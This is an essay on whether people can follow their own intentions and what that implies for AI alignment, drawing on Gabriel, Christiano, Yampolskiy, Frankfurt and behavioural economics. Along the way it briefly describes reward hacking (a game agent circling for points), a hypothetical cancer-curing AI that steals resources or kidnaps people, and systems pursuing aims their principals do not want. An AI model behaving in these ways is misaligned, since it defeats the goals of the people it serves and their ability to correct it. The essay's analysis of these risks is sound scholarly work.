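# Can People Be Aligned with Their Own Intentions, and What Does the Answer Imply for AI?

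## Intentions, values and what it means to align an agent with them

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Much of it concerns future superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every domain, because errors in its aims could be very hard to correct. Some critics argue that alignment is hopeless because no method makes even people act on their own intentions. Judging that claim requires a few concepts from philosophy and machine learning, and care with terms that writers on alignment tend to use loosely.

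*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, and many papers used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. These percentages are uncertain, because annotators agreed on whether a paper defined value only about three times in four. The sample also probably leans towards work built on preferences, since it grew out of four much-cited papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), which started from a database search and reviewed 172 articles, similarly found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

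### A smoker and a friend

Suppose a smoker decides on Sunday to quit. She asks a friend, who also smokes, to help her stick to it. On Thursday, she asks him for a cigarette.

An intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about, and it guides the planning that comes after it. Sunday's decision is an intention in this sense: because of it she throws out her ashtrays and looks for help. What she says aloud is an expressed intention, and by Thursday the friend has heard two of these, which conflict. Her underlying intention is what she was trying to achieve by speaking, or what she would endorse on reflection. On Sunday the two halves of that definition agree, since she was trying to become a non-smoker and would have stood by it. On Thursday they come apart. She is trying to get some nicotine, but if she stopped to think she might well endorse Sunday's plan. (Some philosophers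 and psychologists doubt that anything so definite lies beneath what people say and do.)

A preference is a ranking of options and doesn't commit a person to anything. Outside the bar she prefers having a cigarette now to not having one, but an hour later she may prefer the opposite. Her values are broader and change more slowly. They are what she holds to be good or worth promoting, such as her health, the company of her friends, and running her own life without supervision. Her values can support different answers on Thursday, since her health is a reason for the friend to refuse her, while her independence is a reason to hand over the packet without comment.

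Alignment research borrows two terms from economics for this kind of relationship. The smoker is the principal, the person whose aims count, and the friend is the agent, who acts on her behalf. An AI system can also be the agent.

### Six things an agent could align with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six possible targets for aligning a single agent with the single person directing it. The friend would behave differently under several of them.

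| Target | The agent does | Outside the bar, the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the principal tells it to do | hands over a cigarette |
| Expressed intentions | what the principal intends it to do | works out what she is really after, and probably refuses |
| Revealed preferences | what the principal's behaviour shows she prefers | hands it over, given her years of smoking |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | refuses, if her wish to smoke would not survive the facts |
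| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for her | refuses, whatever she decided on Sunday |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | weighs her health against her right to choose |

Gabriel's label for the second target, "expressed intentions", can be confusing. He means what the principal really intends by their words, which is close to the underlying intention in the smoker example. The literal words fall under his category of "instructions".

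Following instructions literally fails the way it failed King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An agent that understands the intention behind the words avoids this, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between instructions and intentions. But he doubts that this is all alignment requires. To understand an intention, the agent may already need a good grasp of the principal's preferences and values. If a woman trying to quit smoking tells a friend "Help me stick to it," he can't tell from her words whether to snatch a lit cigarette from her hand in front of her boss, and he can only guess by knowing what else she cares about.

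Intentions are also often incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial and leave details for the planner to fill in later. The smoker's plan, for example, contained nothing about Thursday or about bars. An AI system that works at superhuman speed would constantly meet such gaps with no time to ask, so it would need to make sound decisions by default. Some intentions are also bad, because they are irrational, misinformed or aimed at harming someone else. If the smoker had resolved on Sunday to increase to two packets a day, a friend perfectly faithful to her intentions would have helped her do it.

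The remaining targets also have problems. People choose things that harm them, and Gabriel lists addiction, ignorance and steep discounting of the future among the causes. Their preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone with few opportunities may learn to want little. Correcting for bad information and bad reasoning removes some errors, but a well-informed and logical person can still want to hurt herself or others. Her interests are a better guide to her own good, but it may be in her interest to steal, which she is not entitled to do. Gabriel favours principles that let the principal direct the agent within moral limits. To settle who chooses those principles, he looks to fair procedures among people who disagree.

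Most of Gabriel's objections to intentions concern whether an agent *should* serve them without limit. The critics' comparison with human failure is about whether any method *can* make an agent serve them, so intentions matter here even if Gabriel is right that they are not enough.

### Intent alignment and value learning

The most widely used term for an agent that serves its principal in this way is "intent-aligned", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined in 2018. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it means an AI system is trying to do what you want it to do. The definition concerns what the agent is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds. A friend who buys the smoker nicotine gum, unaware that it makes her ill, is therefore intent-aligned. A friend who refuses her a cigarette because he has only two left is not, even though he does what she would want on reflection.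 The definition is less helpful about what "want" means. Outside the bar, an agent trying to do what she wants could be trying to give her a cigarette or to keep her from having one.

An agent needs some way to find out what its principal wants. It can do this through value learning, which means forming a model of what someone values from their behaviour, their words or other evidence. Engineers often use the term more narrowly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to mean learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. The friend in the example has no explicit specification of her values, but he has known her for years and has a fair idea of what they are.

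How much the agent has to learn depends on its job. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two ends of a range. A narrow learner picks up the subgoals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug in a program without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner acquires her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing her goals after she dies. For the smoker, narrow learning would cover getting through Thursday without smoking or causing a scene. Ambitious learning would have to determine how she would trade pleasure against length of life over forty years, and an agent acting on the result might urge her to move away from town and all her friends who smoke.

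Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard because people are uncertain and inconsistent about such trade-offs, and in many cases there is probably no unified "what I want" to find. But stopping at the narrow version is also a problem, because a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. He replies that narrow learning may be able to do more than it seems. People's ordinary subgoals include staying in effective control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want, and an agent could pursue those with great ingenuity while leaving the long-term questions to its users. He admits that how narrow learning relates to controlling superintelligent systems is not well understood.

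### Proxies and what happens to them

Since nobody can write down everything they care about, principals use proxies, which are measurable or statable goals that stand in for the intended ones. The friend cannot watch the smoker all day, so he asks how many packets she has bought this week. The question is reasonable as long as little depends on her answer.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the intended goal once someone tries hard to maximise it. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils have learned. But if the head teacher's job depends on those results, lessons may shrink to practising past papers, which can raise results without any cheating even though pupils learn no more than before.

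*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for an AI agent that exploits loopholes or shortcuts to maximise its reward without achieving the intended goal. Similarly, if parents pay a child a coin for every toy she puts away, she can earn more by tipping the toys out and putting them away again. Gabriel recounts a case in which developers trained an AI agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, both people and machines tend to maximise a proxy once it has become their main objective.

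### Two standards of success

A model of someone's values is a kind of proxy, and how accurate it has to be depends on what will act on it. Value learning is human-level if it is as accurate as that of a person who knows the other well. It is alignment-relevant if it is accurate and robust enough that a powerful system could safely act on it. The friend meets the human-level standard. He is sometimes wrong about the smoker, but the damage he can do is limited, and she complains when he makes a mistake.

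Researchers have argued over which standard matters since chatbots began giving sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Some took those answers as evidence that specifying human values was easier than pessimists had expected. Others replied that judging familiar dilemmas as well as an ordinary person does not identify which aims would stay good under strong optimisation.

The second group can cite a mathematical model from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). The model has a set of possible states of the world, a human value function that scores each state between 0 and 1, and an agent with its own value function. Training guarantees that the two functions disagree on at most a fixed share of the states, and the agent then optimises the world according to its own function. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a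 railway junction, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four. One way to model its power is to multiply the starting probability of each setting by e^(*k* × the value the agent assigns to it), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The number *k* is the agent's optimising power. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.50 at *k* = 0, 0.49 at *k* = 1, about 0.26 at *k* = 10, and below 0.01 at *k* = 50. An agent with the correct table would have reached 0.87 at *k* = 10. The same error therefore does little harm in a weak agent but removes nearly all the expected human value in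 a strong one, because the strong agent is almost certain to choose the setting it is wrong about.

Cross and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their finite model. If people do not value all states equally and rate no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrong state will pass some catastrophic value function. With ten switches, the agent would have to be right about all 1,024 settings. The proof shows that a catastrophic function can pass, but it does not estimate how often training would produce one. A learner that understood the first three settings would have to make an odd mistake to rate a crash above all of them.

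A more ordinary mistake can do similar damage. People choose some things for their own sake and others as a means to those things, and a learner may confuse the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even slight confusion leads to severe misalignment. The smoker avoids bars so that she won't smoke. A friend who thought she wanted to stay at home for its own sake would be a mild nuisance, still discouraging her from going out years after she had quit. A powerful system with the same belief might prevent her from ever going out.

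### Knowing what someone wants and being moved by it

An agent can have a flawless model of a person's values and still not act on them. The friend may misread Thursday's request as a change of mind, in which case better evidence about the smoker would help. But he may also know that she still means to quit, and hand over the cigarette because he dislikes smoking alone. In that case, learning more about her would not change what he does.

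*The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the point to superintelligence. A machine told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, and its designers could not count on it to stop just because it understood that they did not want this. The paper compares this to evolution. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The analogy is loose because natural selection has no intentions and did not train people to care about any, whereas developers do try to train systems to follow theirs. But it does show that an agent can understand an aim without adopting it. A chatbot's correct description of what the smoker would want on reflection is evidence that it understands, but a system could give the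 same description while pursuing something else.

The smoker is in the friend's second position with respect to herself, since reminding her of Sunday's decision tells her nothing new. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science gives a milder case, in which the writer would rather write than scroll and is miserable scrolling, but finds it irresistible. The writer then asks how a computer could work out what people really want when they do not know it themselves. The example does not quite fit that question, because someone who would rather write but scrolls anyway seems to know fairly well what they want. A machine that could observe only what happened on the screen would still have to find out that the writer had meant to write and that the hours of scrolling were a failure to do so.

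## The argument from human failure to AI failure

The critics' argument starts from people like the smoker and the scrolling writer. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A method that works on any general intelligence should work on humans, because humans are general intelligences.
2. Methods that try to make an agent act on underlying intentions fail on humans.
3. A superintelligence is at least as hard to align as a human.
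4. So methods that try to make an agent act on underlying intentions will fail on a superintelligence.

Writers who use the argument tend to state only part of it, and they disagree about how much it proves.

### Humans as a test

Gordon Seidoh Worley, an alignment researcher, gave a cautious version of the argument in an online discussion. He wants alignment schemes that work whatever the agent's design. He thinks such a scheme should at least be able to align humans, since they are general intelligences, if only just, and optimise less strongly than a powerful AI would.

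Worley makes an exception for schemes that give an AI an architecture guaranteeing that it is aligned. Such a scheme cannot be tried on the smoker, because nobody can rebuild her brain to a specification. If "guaranteeing" is read strictly, the exception covers only designs that come with something close to a proof. A looser reading would extend it to any scheme that relies on developers choosing what the system is like inside, which would leave few proposals to test on humans. Worley's wording suits the strict reading better.

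He also allows a scheme to reject an agent, as long as the agent really can't be aligned. A scheme would have been useful if it had correctly predicted that the smoker would break her resolutions, even though she went on smoking.

Worley says that nobody has solved the human version of the problem, but he does not conclude that alignment is hopeless. He expects that solving it without running into Goodhart's law would be a step towards a scheme for aligning much stronger optimisers. Raising a child takes some twenty years, and experiments on people's motives raise ethical problems, so in practice applying his test mostly means looking at how well existing methods have worked.

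### What the premises have to mean

A method that fails on humans does not work on every general intelligence, but developers only need one that works on the system they are building.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that "we would be toast" if the task were to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it. Fortunately, Russell adds, that is not the task. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts this in theory but doubts that it will help in practice. He observed that a leading machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and a safety workshop there at most 100, which suggested that about 1% of researchers were focused on safety. He calculated that even if each of them were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have at most a 9%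 chance of building the first general AI. But workshop attendance is a poor guide to whether that AI will be trained to follow users' intentions, because a company can train its models that way without being run by safety researchers, and the large AI companies do.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that a superintelligence is at least as hard to align as a human, which can be read in two ways. The ordinary reading is that aligning a superintelligence takes more effort, or that fewer schemes succeed. That may well be true, but the argument requires a second reading, that every scheme that would work on a superintelligence would also work on humans. Otherwise, a scheme could fail on humans and still work on a superintelligence, just as the combination to a bank vault won't open the padlock on a garden shed, even though the vault is harder to break into.

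### Yampolskiy's version

Yampolskiy uses human failure differently, asking what would follow if alignment succeeded. He argues that because humanity behaves unsafely, a superintelligence aligned with human values would be "just as unsafe as a typical person", which he calls a pyrrhic victory. He also argues that people don't tolerate human error rates from machines, and that safety can't be partial where human survival is at stake.

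*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online discussion, contains the similar objection that copying human values into an AI would not make it safe, because those values include self-preservation and motives related to ambition, hierarchy and dominance.

Both are good objections to giving a machine a copy of somebody's motives, but serving a person's values is different from having them. If the smoker's friend copied her motives on Thursday, he would want a cigarette for himself, whereas if he served her values, he would want her to stop smoking. Similarly, a system that served her would care about her survival and need not care about its own. Yampolskiy is right that people in control of an AI may give it malicious orders. That is a reason for moral limits of the kind Gabriel favours, but it doesn't show that the system failed to serve its principal.

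*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives another reply, arguing that developers don't have to build systems whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued extremely hard. An ordinary person might be a good colleague even if they would make a terrible absolute ruler. The essay's optimism is greatest for systems of intermediate capability. If people can use those systems to make later ones safe, the first alignment schemes don't have to work on a superintelligence. The reply is weaker when someone eventually has to align a superintelligence.

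Yampolskiy also thinks safety and control conflict. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. One car stops at once in the middle of the motorway, and another looks for a safe place on the hard shoulder. A third guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. A fourth takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy calls only the third car "aligned", and he regards it as a compromise that guarantees neither safety nor control.

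He does give one case in which the less intelligent party gets what it wants. Babies get their far more capable parents to look after them, and are much better off, though they are not in charge. This counts somewhat against the premise that methods fail on humans, since most parents do try to serve someone else's interests. But babies did not design the method, and nobody knows how to build a machine with whatever makes parents care.

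### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that any general alignment scheme should work on humans. Worley holds this view, subject to his exception. The strong conclusion is that alignment is impossible. This follows from human failure only if no method anyone could ever devise would align humans, and if failure on humans rules out success on a superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the claim that friendly AI is theoretically impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he argued that the claim covers every approach and every possible mind, so one counterexample would refute it. He added that human minds are among the possible ones, and that some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time.

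Yampolskiy offers his own proof that one kind of control is impossible. If a system that follows orders literally is given the order "Disobey!", it must disobey, whatever it does. This shows that no system can follow every possible order, but it has little bearing on intent alignment. A person who shouts "Disobey!" at a computer presumably wants something, perhaps to see what happens, and a system could try to satisfy that wish. His overall claim is that nobody can have full safety and full control with complete certainty, but a scheme could fall short of that standard and still be very good.

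*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues for a more limited comparison, that a universally aligned AI agent is no more realistic than a universally aligned human being. An agent's personal code of ethics will never be acceptable to everyone it deals with, in every context. But an agent can still serve a particular person well, as the smoker's friend can without pleasing everyone else in the bar.

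The strong conclusion can also be argued without appealing to human failure. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human intentions and values are too contested and changeable to define a single target. Even with a fixed target, he says, no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use. He cites proofs that checking such properties is computationally intractable for some kinds of system and impossible in general for others. But he grants that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Similarly, it can be easy to prove that a particular ten-line program will stop running, even though no program can determine this for every program. Großmann's argument therefore weakens the hope of a general guarantee but leaves open whether developers could build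 a particular aligned system.

### Four things "aligning humans" can mean

"Align" has at least four meanings when applied to people, depending on whose aims the person is supposed to follow, and the argument so far has not distinguished them. Human failure to align in each sense has a different counterpart in AI.

| Aims to follow | A human failure | The matching AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own intentions | the smoker decides to quit, then smokes | the system does not carry out its own plans |
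| Another person's intentions | the friend hands her a cigarette because he dislikes smoking alone | the system pursues something its principal does not want |
| A society's norms | she lights it in a no-smoking area | the system breaks laws or conventions |
| The reproductive "goal" of evolution | she chooses not to have children | the system acquires aims that differ from what its training rewarded |

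The human record looks worst on self-alignment, a person's alignment with her own intentions. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) describe alignment as a relation between two systems and ask whether a person is aligned with herself. In their simple model, a person has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns those goals into action. On Thursday, one part of the smoker wants nicotine, another wants healthy lungs, and the mechanism produces a request for a cigarette. "What she wants" could refer to that request, to what each part wants, or to the output of a better mechanism, under which no part could be satisfied more without another being satisfied less.

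Kulveit and Hadshar find that under most proposed definitions of alignment, people either are not self-aligned or it is unclear whether they are. A formal definition by Worley, which Yampolskiy reproduces, shows how much depends on the wording. An agent A is aligned with a person H over a set of choices if, for every pair of choices *x* and *y*,

*U*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) implies *U*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*),

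where *U* is the value each of them assigns to a choice. In other words, whenever H likes *y* at least as much as *x*, so does A. If A and H are the same person with one value function, this is always true, and the smoker is perfectly aligned with herself as she lights up. To count her as failing, one has to compare two rankings, such as the one she endorsed on Sunday and the one she acts on in the bar.

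It also matters when someone identifies the intention. Großmann warns that if nobody specifies the intended outcome in advance, almost any bad result can later pass for "unintended". The smoker announced her plan on Sunday, so her case is clear. If she had announced nothing and then regretted the cigarette on Friday, it would be harder to say whether she had failed to act on an intention or formed one afterwards.

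Alignment with another person's intentions is the sense that matters most for intent alignment, and people's record at it is mixed. Employees steal and friends let each other down, but people also leave their children with babysitters and their savings with accountants, usually without regretting it. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) credits social norms and institutions with making it "tolerably safe" to delegate to people, and says that these do not yet constrain AI systems. So people may serve one another well partly because of the rules around them.

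**A society's norms.** According to *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), civilisations have governed self-interested agents by setting boundaries, making rules and correcting what goes wrong, with imperfect but correctable results. Many such rules don't depend on what anyone ultimately wants. A no-smoking sign can keep the smoker from lighting up indoors whether or not she means to quit. These methods may fail too, but a premise about methods that track underlying intentions doesn't cover them.

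**The "goal" of evolution.** Like *The Value Learning Problem*, Inhumain's *AI Alignment Problem Explained*, an anonymous web page, draws on evolution. It uses the comparison to illustrate how a trained system could end up with the wrong aims. The comparison bears on whether training can instil a chosen goal, but natural selection has no intentions, so it can't be an example of a method failing to follow an intention. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* also includes the point that developers can train aligned behaviour directly, so the social dynamics evolution produced need not reappear. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope even treat humans as evidence of success.

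### How the argument changes the subject

The premise that methods fail on humans is most convincing when it is about people's own intentions, but the conclusion people worry about is that a superintelligence will not serve *someone else's* intentions. That conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, just as most people's inability to tickle themselves doesn't imply that nobody else can tickle them.

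Using one meaning of "aligned" throughout avoids the mistake but weakens the argument. If the word means carrying out one's own intentions, the argument implies that a superintelligence would fail to carry out its own plans. A system that kept putting off a plan to seize a power station would be less alarming than one that acted on it. If the word means serving another person, the conclusion is the relevant one, but the many babysitters and accountants who do their jobs are evidence against the premise about humans. That premise could be restated as "no method works on everyone, every time", which is true, but the matching conclusion is that no method will work on every superintelligence, every time. Even that would be serious for a system powerful enough to do irreversible harm, but it is much weaker than the claim that no aligned superintelligence is possible.

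A defender might answer that failure at self-alignment makes alignment with others look even less likely. The smoker knows her own plan better than anyone and gains the most from it, so if she can't follow it, an outsider seems unlikely to. But she fails because she craves nicotine, and an outsider may not. A friend who had never smoked, for example, would find it easier to leave the packet alone.

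Another defence moves the problem from the agent to the principal. *How the Human Psychological Program Undermines AI Alignment* calls people's alignment with their own best values a necessary precursor to AI alignment, because an AI aligned with people who don't live up to their ethics may not be ethical. Kulveit and Hadshar also argue that researchers cannot leave conflict within the principal for a powerful AI to sort out. Such conflict does make it harder to say what the agent should do. But calling self-alignment a necessary precursor goes too far, at least for modest tasks. The smoker asked her friend for help because she didn't trust herself to keep to her plan, and he could help before she got any better at keeping to it.

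### Why a method failed

If a scheme fails on people, the cause of the failure determines how much less confident we should be that it would work on an AI. If the friend rewards the smoker for buying fewer packets, the smoker may borrow cigarettes from colleagues and smoke as much as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and an AI rewarded for reducing the number of packets could do something similar. If the smoker promises to quit but breaks the promise because of nicotine withdrawal, we learn much less about AI from the failure.

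*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, another online discussion, describes a cause of human failure that may not apply to AI. Parents influence what a child finds rewarding only indirectly, and sometimes in the opposite direction from what they intended, whereas programmers write an AI's reward function themselves. The same passage adds that this contrast is weaker if programmers cannot fully see what the AI is thinking. Writing the reward function also doesn't determine what the system will come to want, so other causes of failure remain.

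A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the cause matters. Say that a scheme has a 0.30 chance of working on AI before anyone looks at how it does on people. If it does work on AI, it has a 0.5 chance of failing on humans. If it does not, the chance of failing on humans is 0.95. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that it works on AI, given that it failed on humans:

(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.15 / 0.815 ≈ 0.18.

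So a scheme's failure on people is evidence that it would also fail on AI, but the evidence is far from conclusive. This result is sensitive to the 0.5, which is how often a scheme that is good enough for AI would still fail on people.

| Chance that a scheme that works on AI fails on humans | Chance that it works on AI, after failing on humans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
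| 0.9 | 0.29 |

The top row shows the case that the strong conclusion requires, in which any scheme that works on a superintelligence must also work on humans. In the bottom row, most failures on humans come from something peculiar to humans, so the estimate barely changes from 0.30. The schemes that Worley exempts would not change it at all, because nobody can try them on people.

With the same numbers, passing the test would be more informative than failing it. If a scheme worked on humans, the probability that it works on AI would rise from 0.30 to about 0.81, because only 5% of the schemes that don't work on AI would work on humans. This supports Worley's use of humans as a test more than it supports the critics' pessimism, though the probability would rise less if methods often worked on people for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as a wish to be liked.

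Critics can point out that many schemes have failed on humans. Those failures are much stronger evidence about AI if the schemes failed for different reasons than if they all failed for the same one. If ten ways of quitting smoking all fail because of nicotine withdrawal, the last nine failures add very little evidence about AI beyond the first.

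## Whether people have underlying intentions

The premise that methods fail to make people act on their underlying intentions assumes that people have such intentions. The smoker seems to have one, because she announced it on Sunday and would probably stand by it if someone asked her calmly. But much of what people want is less settled, and some economists and alignment researchers doubt that there is always a fact about what a person really wants.

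### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gives an influential account of what makes one desire more truly a person's own than another. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act their will. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, by Sider, defines a second-order volition as "a wanting that something be your will". Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but who doesn't want to take the drug.

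Frankfurt then compares addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and he wants to act on that desire rather than the craving. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt calls an addict a "wanton" if he has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

On this account, the smoker on Thursday is an unwilling addict, and her underlying intention is to quit. Her second-order volition is part of her current psychology, so nobody has to imagine what she would think under better conditions. The account also explains why two people who behave identically can need different things from a friend. A friend who gives a willing addict his drug is giving him what he wants on every level, which isn't true of an unwilling addict.

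The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and asked why they should have any special authority. The smoker may want her desire to quit to override her desire to smoke, and also wish she policed her own pleasures less. Frankfurt thought a person could settle such conflicts by committing decisively to one desire. But he accepted that some people might never do so, and would then have no second-order volition on the matter. So on his account, only people who have made up their minds have definite intentions.

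### Advice from a better-informed self

Another approach is to consider what a person would want if she knew more and reasoned better. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

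This ideal adviser takes the real person's weaknesses into account, so his advice can differ from what he would do himself. Michael Smith, who defends a similar theory, gives the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But in fact he would lose his temper when he got close and hit the man with his racket, so a sensible adviser would tell him to keep away. Likewise, a smoker with perfect self-control could stand outside the bar with a packet of cigarettes in her pocket, but she would advise the real smoker to go back inside.

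Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, extends the idea to humanity as a whole. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred wants box B in Yudkowsky's sense. Yudkowsky allowed that extrapolation might not always produce an answer. He used "spread" for cases where the result is unpredictable and "muddle" for those where a person's wishes contradict one another, and he wanted the AI to hold back in both.

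David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know everything needed to compare the lives a person might lead. The adviser would have to know what living each life is like, but some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who remembers twenty years in a city cannot know first-hand what it is like to have spent a whole life in a village and heard of nothing else. The adviser might forget each life before sampling the next and then recover all the memories at the end, but nobody knows how a person would react to remembering a hundred lives at once. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see ordinary life as most people see severe brain damage, and conclude that her real self would be better off dead.

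Connie Rosati added in 1995 that acquiring so much information would change the adviser's personality. How it changed her would depend on what she was like beforehand and the order in which she learned things, so one person could have many possible advisers. It is also unclear why the smoker should defer to an adviser who has become a very different sort of person.

These objections are much stronger against full information than against modest corrections. Lonnie needs to learn one fact about dehydration, and every plausible adviser would tell him the same thing. Coherent extrapolated volition needs far more than that. Kulveit and Hadshar think it is aimed at the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could implement. They say much of the self-unalignment problem is the question of what Yudkowsky's list of requirements means in terms of training objectives and code.

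### The inner rational agent

Behavioural economists face the same difficulty in practice. They have found that people's choices depend on seemingly irrelevant details, yet many of them also want to advise governments on what would make people better off. A common solution is to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what someone would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach presupposes that inside every person there is a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it wants.

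In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked the price at which they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money. But the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers, probably because losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

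Even a flawless reasoner may lack a fixed preference, which is a problem for an advocate of purification who defines the right value as whatever such a reasoner would give. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find no single correct way to weigh one against the other. If so, he makes no error in taking whichever is at the front, just as Joe does. He could force himself to adopt a fixed preference, but he would be inventing it, not discovering what Joe had wanted all along.

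They also give a real example of someone reflecting on his preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2. This conflicts with expected utility theory, which he championed, and which says that a rational person averages the values of the possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Let *u* be the value he places on a prize, with nothing worth 0. Then his first preference means that

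*u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2.5 million) + 0.89 *u*($500,000),

and so 0.11 *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2.5 million). His second preference means exactly the opposite.

Savage resolved the conflict by asking himself whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he switched to the safer option in choice 2 and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct resolution. His theory required him to give up one of the two preferences, but it didn't determine which one. If an underlying intention is defined as "what she would endorse on reflection", then two people who start with the same conflicting preferences could reflect equally well and end up with different intentions.

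They acknowledge that their criticism does not apply everywhere. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who accidentally picks the more expensive tariff has clearly made a mistake.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied to a related essay by Sugden in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017). He and the economist Richard Thaler had popularised nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented, without removing any options. Nudges are meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein argues that this standard works well when someone already has a clear goal. In one of his examples, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so he is grateful for his doctor's text messages. In another, Ted is unable to stop smoking until disturbing pictures on cigarette packets make him quit, and he is glad they did.

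Sunstein admits that other cases are harder. Suppose Mary would prefer whichever health plan her insurer enrolled her in, whether a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover. The insurer then cannot use her judgement to choose the default. Sunstein thinks someone has to ask directly which plan would be better for her, but he points out that the standard still excludes any plan she would dislike once she had it.

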